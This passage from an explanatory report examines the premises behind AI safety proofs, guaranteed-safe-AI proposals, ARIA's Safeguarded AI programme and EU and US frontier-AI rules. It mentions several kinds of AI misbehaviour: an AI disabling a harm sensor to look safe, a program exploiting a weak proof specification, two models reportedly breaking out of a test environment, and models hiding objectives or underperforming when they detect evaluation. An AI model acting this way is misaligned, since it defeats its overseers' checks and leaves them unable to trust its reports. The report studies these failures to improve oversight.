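| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 300 million |

If ε is one in a million, the proof supports only a 37% chance that the AI will meet the specification throughout. The AI can behave safely even when its model is wrong, so the other 63% is not the chance of an accident.

The formula is also valid only if ε holds at every step, whatever happened earlier. If ε is only each step's overall chance of error, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − nε. For a million steps at ε = 10⁻⁶, that minimum is zero, because every run could contain exactly one error.

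Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for a period of 1,000 steps is 99.9%. Over a thousand such periods in a row, the guarantee falls to 37%, unless somebody finds and corrects the model's errors between periods.

Somebody therefore has to vouch for ε. At ten steps a second, about a year of testing could support a value of 10⁻⁸, but only if the tests resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will probably create situations nobody has seen before. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research on learning environment models with measurable error. A measurement would be better evidence than a developer's estimate, but measurements from familiar situations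 may not apply to new ones. For those, the developer still chooses ε unless a regulator asks somebody else to set it.

### How far an input may change

Robustness proofs need no model of the environment because they cover only an AI's inputs and outputs. Neural networks, the learned programs behind most modern AI, can change their answer when somebody alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness proof shows that no change within a stated set can alter the network's answer for a particular image. The developer usually picks the size and shape of that set.

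An invented network with two inputs shows how much depends on this choice. It looks at a road sign and measures the brightness of the lettering, x₁, and of the background, x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates

score = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 0.2)

and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. For a sign with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the network recognises it.

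Now let each brightness change separately by up to r. In the worst case, the lettering gets darker by r and the background gets brighter by r, which lowers the score to 0.2 − 3r. Other sets of changes have other worst cases:

| Allowed change | Lowest score | Still a stop sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Each brightness changes separately by up to 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes, proved |
| Each brightness changes separately by up to 0.1 | −0.1 | Not always |
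| Both change together by up to 0.15, as when the light changes | 0.05 | Yes, proved |
| A pale sticker raises the background to 0.9 | −0.7 | No |

A company could truthfully advertise that its network is "proved robust to brightness changes of up to 0.15", although changes of 0.1 can defeat it when parts of the sign change separately. The 0.15 figure covers only changes that affect the whole sign equally, but it sounds better because it is larger.

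Real networks have many layers and far more inputs. A verifier often computes a range for each intermediate value, and these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. A proof may therefore fail even when the network is robust, and it is more likely to fail for a large set of changes, which gives developers another reason to choose a small set.

The proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is right. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can be provably robust in that mistake. The proof doesn't cover what the car does next, either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification about outcomes needs a model of the environment.

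### Listening to the most worried theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a limit on harm that would hold even when nobody knows which model is right. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is right. If the committee always acts on the highest estimate of harm, it never underestimates the true risk.

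A committee that listened to every wild theory would never allow anything, so the method drops theories that fit the evidence badly. It starts by giving each theory a prior weight, which is its probability before any data arrive, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. To judge a proposed action, it does the following:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
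2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it.
3. It takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept.
4. It rejects the action if that estimate is above a set limit.

Here is an invented case with four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
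| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 1% |

With α = 0.1, only A and B remain and the estimate is 0.5%. With α = 0.05, C remains too and the estimate rises to 20%. If the limit is 1%, whether the AI may act depends on the choice of α.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the method's estimate, provided that

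α < δ × (the prior weight of the true theory).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory started with a weight of one in 1,000, α must be below 0.00005. If it started with one in a million, α must be a thousand times smaller. Nobody can know the right value, because that would require knowing which theory is true. A developer who chooses the list of theories, their weights and α is therefore also claiming that the true theory is on the list and has enough weight. If it is missing, its weight is zero and no value of α is small enough.

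They tested the method in a game with ten slot machines, in which the player doesn't know how the machines' features determine their payouts. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game, so seeking higher payouts conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all with equal prior weight. The true rule was always among them, so the experiment made the main premise true by design.

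Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a value of α near 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. A value near zero prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1,024. The estimates of danger were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When α was large, the method usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

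The limit on harm also matters. Even a player who knew the true rule died often when the limit was 10% per move. If every move carried a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying within 25 moves would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

An AI learns about harm from records. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails. After that, the data fit the second theory better, and an AI could appear safe by disabling a sensor. Bengio and colleagues showed that a small enough α will probably keep both theories under consideration until the first failure. The AI could then avoid tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

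They listed several obstacles to practical use. A complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with, so the method may have to rely on partial theories. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Can anyone model a body or a reader?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that no engineered system has the kind of proof about physical behaviour that these researchers want for AI. Engineers formally checked the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but only for faults in the code, and nobody proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

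A proof for the DNA machine would be much harder. Dickson thought it would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from measurements of a real body. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google scientists several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

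One reader, commenting on Dickson's article, called this criticism unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much simpler machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The objection is good for that machine, which could compare each order with a list of those pathogens, so the proof wouldn't need a model of the body. But the list would be a premise, and it wouldn't include a virus nobody had seen before.

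A co-author of the plan answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is sound. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers call a model an over-approximation if it allows everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by having the verifier check a range of things people might do.

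A reader of the reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows people to do anything at all with a chatbot's answer is sound and easy to produce, but it's useless. The developer couldn't use it to prove that even a bus timetable is harmless, because somebody might use the timetable to follow a neighbour home. To get a useful proof, the developer has to rule out some behaviour, and so has to choose a bound on what people will do, like the limit on other drivers' braking in RSS.

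Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if AI is dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough. But a safety proof has to cover every plan an AI might use, while an AI can cause harm with just one that works. The AI's own model of the world might also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

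The specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A developer could also use a measurable substitute, such as whether the advice leads to complaints, but the AI might then learn to give bad advice that people don't notice. Dickson raises a similar difficulty with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

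Another reader of the reply thought that monitoring an AI in operation would be "entirely pointless" if its developers believed they had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues do want run-time monitors and a backup controller, which is consistent with offering a guarantee because the guarantee holds only while its model of the world is accurate. The criticism applies better to the name "guaranteed safe", because buyers who hear it may not ask about the premises, just as some buyers of Windows 2000 probably never read its protection profile.

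The main reply to all these objections is that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that safety proofs state theirs. Testing does assume that later use will resemble the tests, and developers rarely write that assumption down as precisely as a proof requires. But stating a premise doesn't make it true, and a regulator can challenge it only if somebody can read the proof's model of the world. This favours models that experts can audit over simulators that nobody can inspect.

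Dickson's last objection, which is harder to answer, is that a customer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in the laboratory, with its actual wiring and chips. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a company's servers, because the customer never sees the system. Dickson concluded that such proofs would have to come with intensive, continuous inspections.

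### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only if a "gatekeeper" verifies its actions.

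In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work, and ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably appear without ARIA's help.

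ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The agency explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

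These changes moved the programme towards software, where premises are easier to justify, though ARIA did not give the difficulty of modelling people and physical systems as a reason for them. Existing projects on physical systems continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but ARIA's description of the project doesn't include a safety guarantee for a working supply chain. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

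The new cybersecurity work began with a £20 million call for proposals in May 2026, and by October ARIA was funding eight projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call document, sets out a cycle that addresses premises directly:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a piece of software and proves that it meets a stated specification under a stated model of what attackers can do.
2. For one week, an independent "red team" tries to break it. The red team can watch the earlier work, and its job includes finding attacks that the specification or the premises left out.
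3. For one week, the first team studies the results and chooses its next target.

The teams have to publish their specifications and proofs. The projects run until November 2027, so most of the results are still to come.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. The proof would cover how the software registers devices, distributes keys and withdraws access, but it would still assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. If the issuer gave an impostor a valid identity, the software could let the impostor in without violating its specification.

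ARIA argues that an attacker would have "nothing left" to find if a proof confined a program to its intended behaviour. In a footnote, it excludes attacks that rely on tricking staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't use routes such as phishing or supplier tampering account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would therefore not prevent most of that cost, although defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks.

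The evidence is better for verified software than for guaranteed safe AI as a whole. ARIA cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a toy example with a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. However, "harmless advice" lacks the exact specification that addition has. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the methods available at the time could not provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

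### When proofs become cheap

Proofs have always taken a lot of work. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. AI is quickly reducing the work required. ARIA cites a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues (2025) in which ordinary language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with machine-checked proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Newer models are considerably stronger.

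A small proof checker can confirm such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it, but people still have to justify the premises. Suppose a project needs 90 weeks to prove a program safe and 10 weeks to justify the premises. If AI makes the proving 100 times faster, it takes less than a week, and justifying the premises becomes about 92% of the work. As Ammann puts it, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

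This partly confirms the view of Dickson, who expected AI to help with proving but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. Ammann also lists as an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system in front of them.

Cheap proofs also make it easier to choose premises dishonestly or carelessly. A company can try only a few sets of premises when each attempt takes an expert several weeks, but if an attempt costs a few pounds in computing time, it can try a thousand and submit the one that makes its product look best. The proof would be valid, but it would be even weaker evidence of safety than in the case that worried De Millo and colleagues.

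An assessor can use the same tools to test a proof. Given the formal files, an AI could easily run a sensitivity analysis on every bound. ARIA's publication rule would let outsiders do this too.

The specification also matters more when an AI writes the program. Dalrymple argued in ARIA's interview that cheating a proof checker is much harder for an AI than cheating a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. ARIA also expects AI to find flaws in proof checkers, and it invited projects to verify the checkers.

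AI could write proofs and also help people examine their premises. Ammann wants tools that point out hidden premises, unusual cases and counterexamples, so that a small human team can oversee many AI agents. These tools would be most useful if they didn't miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the premises. Programmers in separate teams made many of the same mistakes in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini described. Two copies of one AI model would probably be even less independent.

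## What AI rules now ask about premises

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States require developers of the most capable models to document how they manage extreme risks. They don't require proofs, though AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. The document still contains an argument for safety, and the developer chooses the premises.

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and argues that it won't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. This invented argument has four premises:

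- The company's testers got the model to show everything it can do in biology.
- Filters block 99% of dangerous requests.
- The volunteers in the company's trial were as skilled as a likely attacker.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

The laws differ in how much the company has to write about these premises and who reads it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the company writes | Who checks |
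|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the company follows the Code of Practice | In force | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning would fail | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework and reports on its models | No compulsory independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar documents | No compulsory independent audit |
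| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Similar documents | An independent auditor, every year |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against intruders. The article doesn't mention premises. A company can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the European Commission that it has another adequate method.

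The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

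A signatory writes a framework, which sets out its general policy, and a Model Report for each model. Four passages deal directly with premises:

1. The framework has to define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable.
2. The Model Report has to give a detailed justification for why this particular model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin.
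3. The report has to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.
4. The report has to explain uncertainties and "assumptions" about how people will use the model and build it into other products.

The third passage is unusually useful. Under it, the chatbot company might write that its justification fails if somebody publishes a trick that gets more than 1% of dangerous requests past the filters, or if customers connect the chatbot to software that designs DNA. If either happens, the company has to update its report. The AI Office can also see which possibilities the company left out.

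The safety margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, for later improvements, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose the company considers the risk unacceptable once beginners using the chatbot can complete 50% of the steps in a planning exercise. Its volunteers completed 38%. It adds 6 percentage points for abilities its testers may have missed and 5 for later improvements. The total is 49%, so it can release the chatbot. If it had added 8 points for missed abilities, the total would have been 51%, which is above the limit. The margin is therefore another premise that the developer chooses. The AI Office could ask how far earlier tests had fallen short, since the code lists the accuracy of similar past assessments among the things a margin should reflect.

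The code sets a minimum for the premise about theft. The company's security has to aim to stop insiders, as well as outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Murray and van Oorschot worried that developers could make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker, and the minimum limits how weak that attacker can be. A foreign intelligence agency could easily exceed this minimum, but the company has to include one only if it expects one to attack.

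The code also has a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use it, the company must foresee no materially different dangers, find no more than negligible increases in benchmark scores, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The company then doesn't have to publish a summary for the new model or give outside evaluators access to it for monitoring after release. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the earlier model without having gone through the code's full assessment. The company only needs to know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Boeing's 737 MAX also benefited from rules that focused on changes from an earlier design.

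The code lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety measures. Such guarantees are the goal of guaranteed safe AI, but no signatory has to provide one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

### Who can challenge a Model Report

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, and the company may redact it only where national security laws require. This gives the AI Office better access than the authority that approves driverless shuttles, which may have to read the hazard analysis at the manufacturer's offices. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. A reader of these samples might notice that the supposed beginners in the chatbot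 trial asked questions only a biologist would think of.

Independent evaluators can test some premises. Unless the shortcut applies, a signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The second version lets them measure what the model can do without filters. The signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

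Other outsiders see much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the conditions under which the justification would fail. A virologist who knew that one of those conditions had already occurred might therefore never find out that it invalidated the justification.

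The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to 1 September.

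*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 and still missed the premises about pilots. The unit's size matters because a model can go on sale without the AI Office's approval, so the chatbot stays on the market if no official studies the four premises closely.

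Regulators can be late to learn that a premise is false. OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from what was supposed to be a test environment. Testers who give a model dangerous tasks rely on the premise that it can't reach real systems, which was false in this case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

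### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties. Developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

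None of these duties is specifically about premises. The chatbot company must publish its approach, but it can call its filters "robust" instead of committing to 99%. *California SB 53* (2025) states that its purpose is to create more transparency, and that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

The penalties may even discourage precise premises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a company promises to withdraw its chatbot when the filters block less than 99% of dangerous requests, the state can check whether it kept that promise, so the company runs a greater risk of a fine than one that promises to "take appropriate action".

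New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with California's law because both generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. Because three states now have similar rules, the firm expects them to act as a national standard in practice.

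The Illinois framework must cover catastrophic risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audit checks whether the developer complies with this framework, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

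Suppose the chatbot company's framework requires a trial with 20 volunteers over two weeks. An auditor can confirm from the records that 20 people took part, then report that the company complied. But if all 20 were arts students who stopped after an hour each day, the company would learn little from the trial about what a determined attacker with a chemistry degree could do. An auditor who knows the subject might point this out, but the company would still have complied with the framework. Common Criteria evaluators face a similar limit when they take a product's premises as true.

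The audit is still useful, because a premise about the company's own conduct can be false too. If the company says that staff review every alert from its filters within an hour, the auditor can look for reviews that took longer.

### A proposal in Congress

According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year. Penalties that large would give a company a stronger reason to fix a known problem, but they would affect the premises of its safety proof only if the board could examine those premises and reject bad ones.

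### What companies disclose

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% means the company barely mentions the criterion, 50% means it covers the criterion moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two more checked every score.

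Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. Five of the criteria bear closely on premises:

| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| The premises behind measures against loss of control | Google DeepMind, 50% | 10 of the 12 scored 10% or less |
| Evidence that those measures are sufficient | OpenAI, 50% | All others scored 10% or less |
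| Evidence that security measures are sufficient | Amazon, 50% | 8 of the 12 scored 10% or less |
| Evidence that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Six companies, 25% | The other six scored lower |
| Reasons why the chosen thresholds keep risk acceptable | Google DeepMind, 50% | 6 of the 12 scored 10% or less |

("Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.)

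The top scores aren't very impressive either. Google DeepMind earned its 50% in the first row for recognising that such measures depend on premises, such as what a model is inclined to do, but it didn't set out the premises for each measure. A DO-178C applicant that left out a proof's premises in this way would fail to meet the standard. Amazon earned its score in the third row partly for using formal methods to verify some of its security measures.

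None of the twelve frameworks set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The invented company's figure of 99% would be more precise than anything in them. Many companies promised to act if a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift", but didn't say how much help is meaningful. OpenAI did define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it wasn't clear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how wrong a premise could be before the risk became unacceptable.

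Some premises concerned other companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks let each company consider competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. This may be true, but two companies could each lower their safeguards because the other had, and the public would still face a large risk even though each company was right that it was adding little.

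Developers could also change their frameworks after seeing test results. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it shows why a regulator should keep old versions of frameworks, as De Millo and colleagues' point about independence suggests. Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened several other commitments without clearly explaining why. The EU's code requires signatories to record how and why they have changed their frameworks.

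The study measured only what companies wrote in one type of document, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores, or badly despite careful private analysis. The researchers didn't count model cards, the reports that many companies publish with new models, which may contain more of the reasoning about a particular model. They also had to judge whether a vague sentence deserved 25% or 50%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy, in February 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which company is safest today, but they support the narrower finding that outsiders could rarely learn from the frameworks what the companies' safety arguments assumed.

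### What a model's answers can't show

Better disclosure would help only if there were evidence for the premises. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the usual tests can't provide that evidence for some of the most important premises. These tests are based on a model's outputs, so a model that pursues a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it recognises a test would get the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

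Suppose a model without a hidden objective always passes the test, and a model that hides one passes 99% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence is then (1 − 0.99)/(1 + 0.99), or about 0.005, even lower than the 0.09 for Boeing's simulator test. Running the test a thousand times doesn't help much if a model that can recognise it once can recognise it every time.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing for many other claims. It can show whether a model treats groups of people differently, how well it copes with specified changes to its inputs, that it has a particular ability, or that it stays within narrow limits. They single out AI Verify, Singapore's testing scheme, as a good example because it breaks broad principles into separate, testable claims. Under this view, the chatbot company could use tests to support its premise about filters, at least for the kinds of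 requests it tried. But it couldn't use tests alone to show that the model wasn't deliberately hiding its knowledge of biology.

To see how common the problem is, they compared 21 laws, standards and other policy documents with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They thought special access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that SB 53 would require tools and access that nobody yet provides at scale. These findings depend partly on their judgement of what evaluators should be able to see, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, including Article 55 and SB 53.

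The title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper also overstates what the law requires. Under Article 55, companies must assess and mitigate risks, but they need not prove that a model has no hidden objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may be able to satisfy a law with documents alone. The EU's code does cover the problem, since its definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. The code suggests that companies measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, but lets them choose the method.

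One alternative is to look inside the model. In one experiment cited by Seth and Sankarapu, a simple statistical tool called a linear probe used a model's internal activity to detect 95–99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million answers the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. It also requires access to the model's internals, which regulators' independent evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu admit that these methods are immature and could themselves give false confidence, so they propose only a voluntary trial.

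Another approach is to design the surrounding system so that a model can do little harm even if it has a hidden objective. An assistant that writes software, for instance, might have no internet access and need a person's approval for every change. This resembles the hardware interlocks that made the Therac-25 less dependent on its software. The company could then drop the premise that the model has no hidden objectives, but it would need to show that the reviewer notices harmful changes and that the assistant can't reach the internet. Ordinary tests can check much of this. For example, the company could slip harmful changes into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

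## What AI regulators could demand

Current AI laws require developers to write down some of their premises but seldom require them to show that the premises are true. A regulator could also demand evidence for each premise, tests of how wrong it can be, and disclosure to the people most likely to notice a mistake. A safety argument with just one multiplication can illustrate what these demands would add.

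### Two filters that miss the same requests

Suppose a chatbot company runs every request through two filters, each of which misses 1% of harmful requests. The company multiplies the two rates and concludes that 0.01% of harmful requests get past both. That is correct if the filters' errors are independent, meaning that the second filter is no more likely to miss a request because the first one did. If the second filter misses 30% of what the first missed, 0.3% get through, thirty times as many.

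Two filters could easily miss the same requests. Suppose attackers disguise one harmful request in 30, for instance as a riddle, and each filter catches every plain request but misses 30% of the disguised ones. Each filter then misses 1% of all harmful requests (1/30 × 0.3), and both miss 0.3% (1/30 × 0.3 × 0.3). Programs written by the separate teams that Littlewood and Strigini described also tended to fail on the same hard inputs.

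An attacker who noticed the weakness would disguise every request, and 9% of them would get through. If each attempt had the same chance, at least one of eight would succeed 53% of the time.

Testing the filters one at a time can't reveal any of this, because each would still miss 1%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies, warns more generally that safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

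### A register of premises

A regulator could require the company to keep a register of every premise in its safety argument. Developers of aircraft software already have to describe and justify the premises of a proof, and a register would add a named owner and an expiry condition. The company's entry for independence might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | The second filter misses 1% of the harmful requests that get past the first. |
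| Use in the argument | Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.01%. |
| Source | The safeguards team chose it to simplify the calculation. |
| Evidence | Each filter missed 100 of 10,000 harmful test requests. Nobody has checked whether they missed the same ones. |
| Effect if false | Up to 100 times as many harmful requests get through. |
| Breaking point | The company accepts a combined miss rate of at most 0.05%, so the second filter may miss at most 5% of what the first missed. |
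| Owner | The head of safeguards |
| Expires | When either filter or the chatbot changes, when somebody publishes a way past the filters, or after six months |

A reviewer would see from the evidence line that the company tested both filters but has no evidence for the premise it needs, that their errors are independent. The company could easily get some by running the same 10,000 requests through both filters and counting how many get past both. About one will if the errors are independent, compared with about 30 if the second filter misses 30% of what the first missed.

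*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes two practices from safety engineering that resemble parts of such a register. Engineers keep hazard logs to track each danger and what they are doing about it, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Naming an owner makes it less likely that a premise is accepted only because everyone thinks somebody else has checked it.

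The expiry condition matters more for AI than for a stent or an aircraft, because AI companies change their products more often. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update triggered one, the company would constantly be renewing entries.

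The regulator could also require more evidence for a premise when more depends on it, as the FDA does for computer models. If the first filter missed 2% of harmful requests instead of 1%, twice as many would get through both filters. If the second filter missed everything the first missed, a hundred times as many would. Independence therefore needs much more testing than either filter's exact miss rate. The company should calculate what would happen if each premise were false, however unlikely it thinks that is, because Boeing's confidence in its pilots helped keep its hazard rating low.

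A register will omit any premise the company hasn't noticed. The company can also fill in every line without learning anything. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", in which a document only rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

### Breaking points and outside testers

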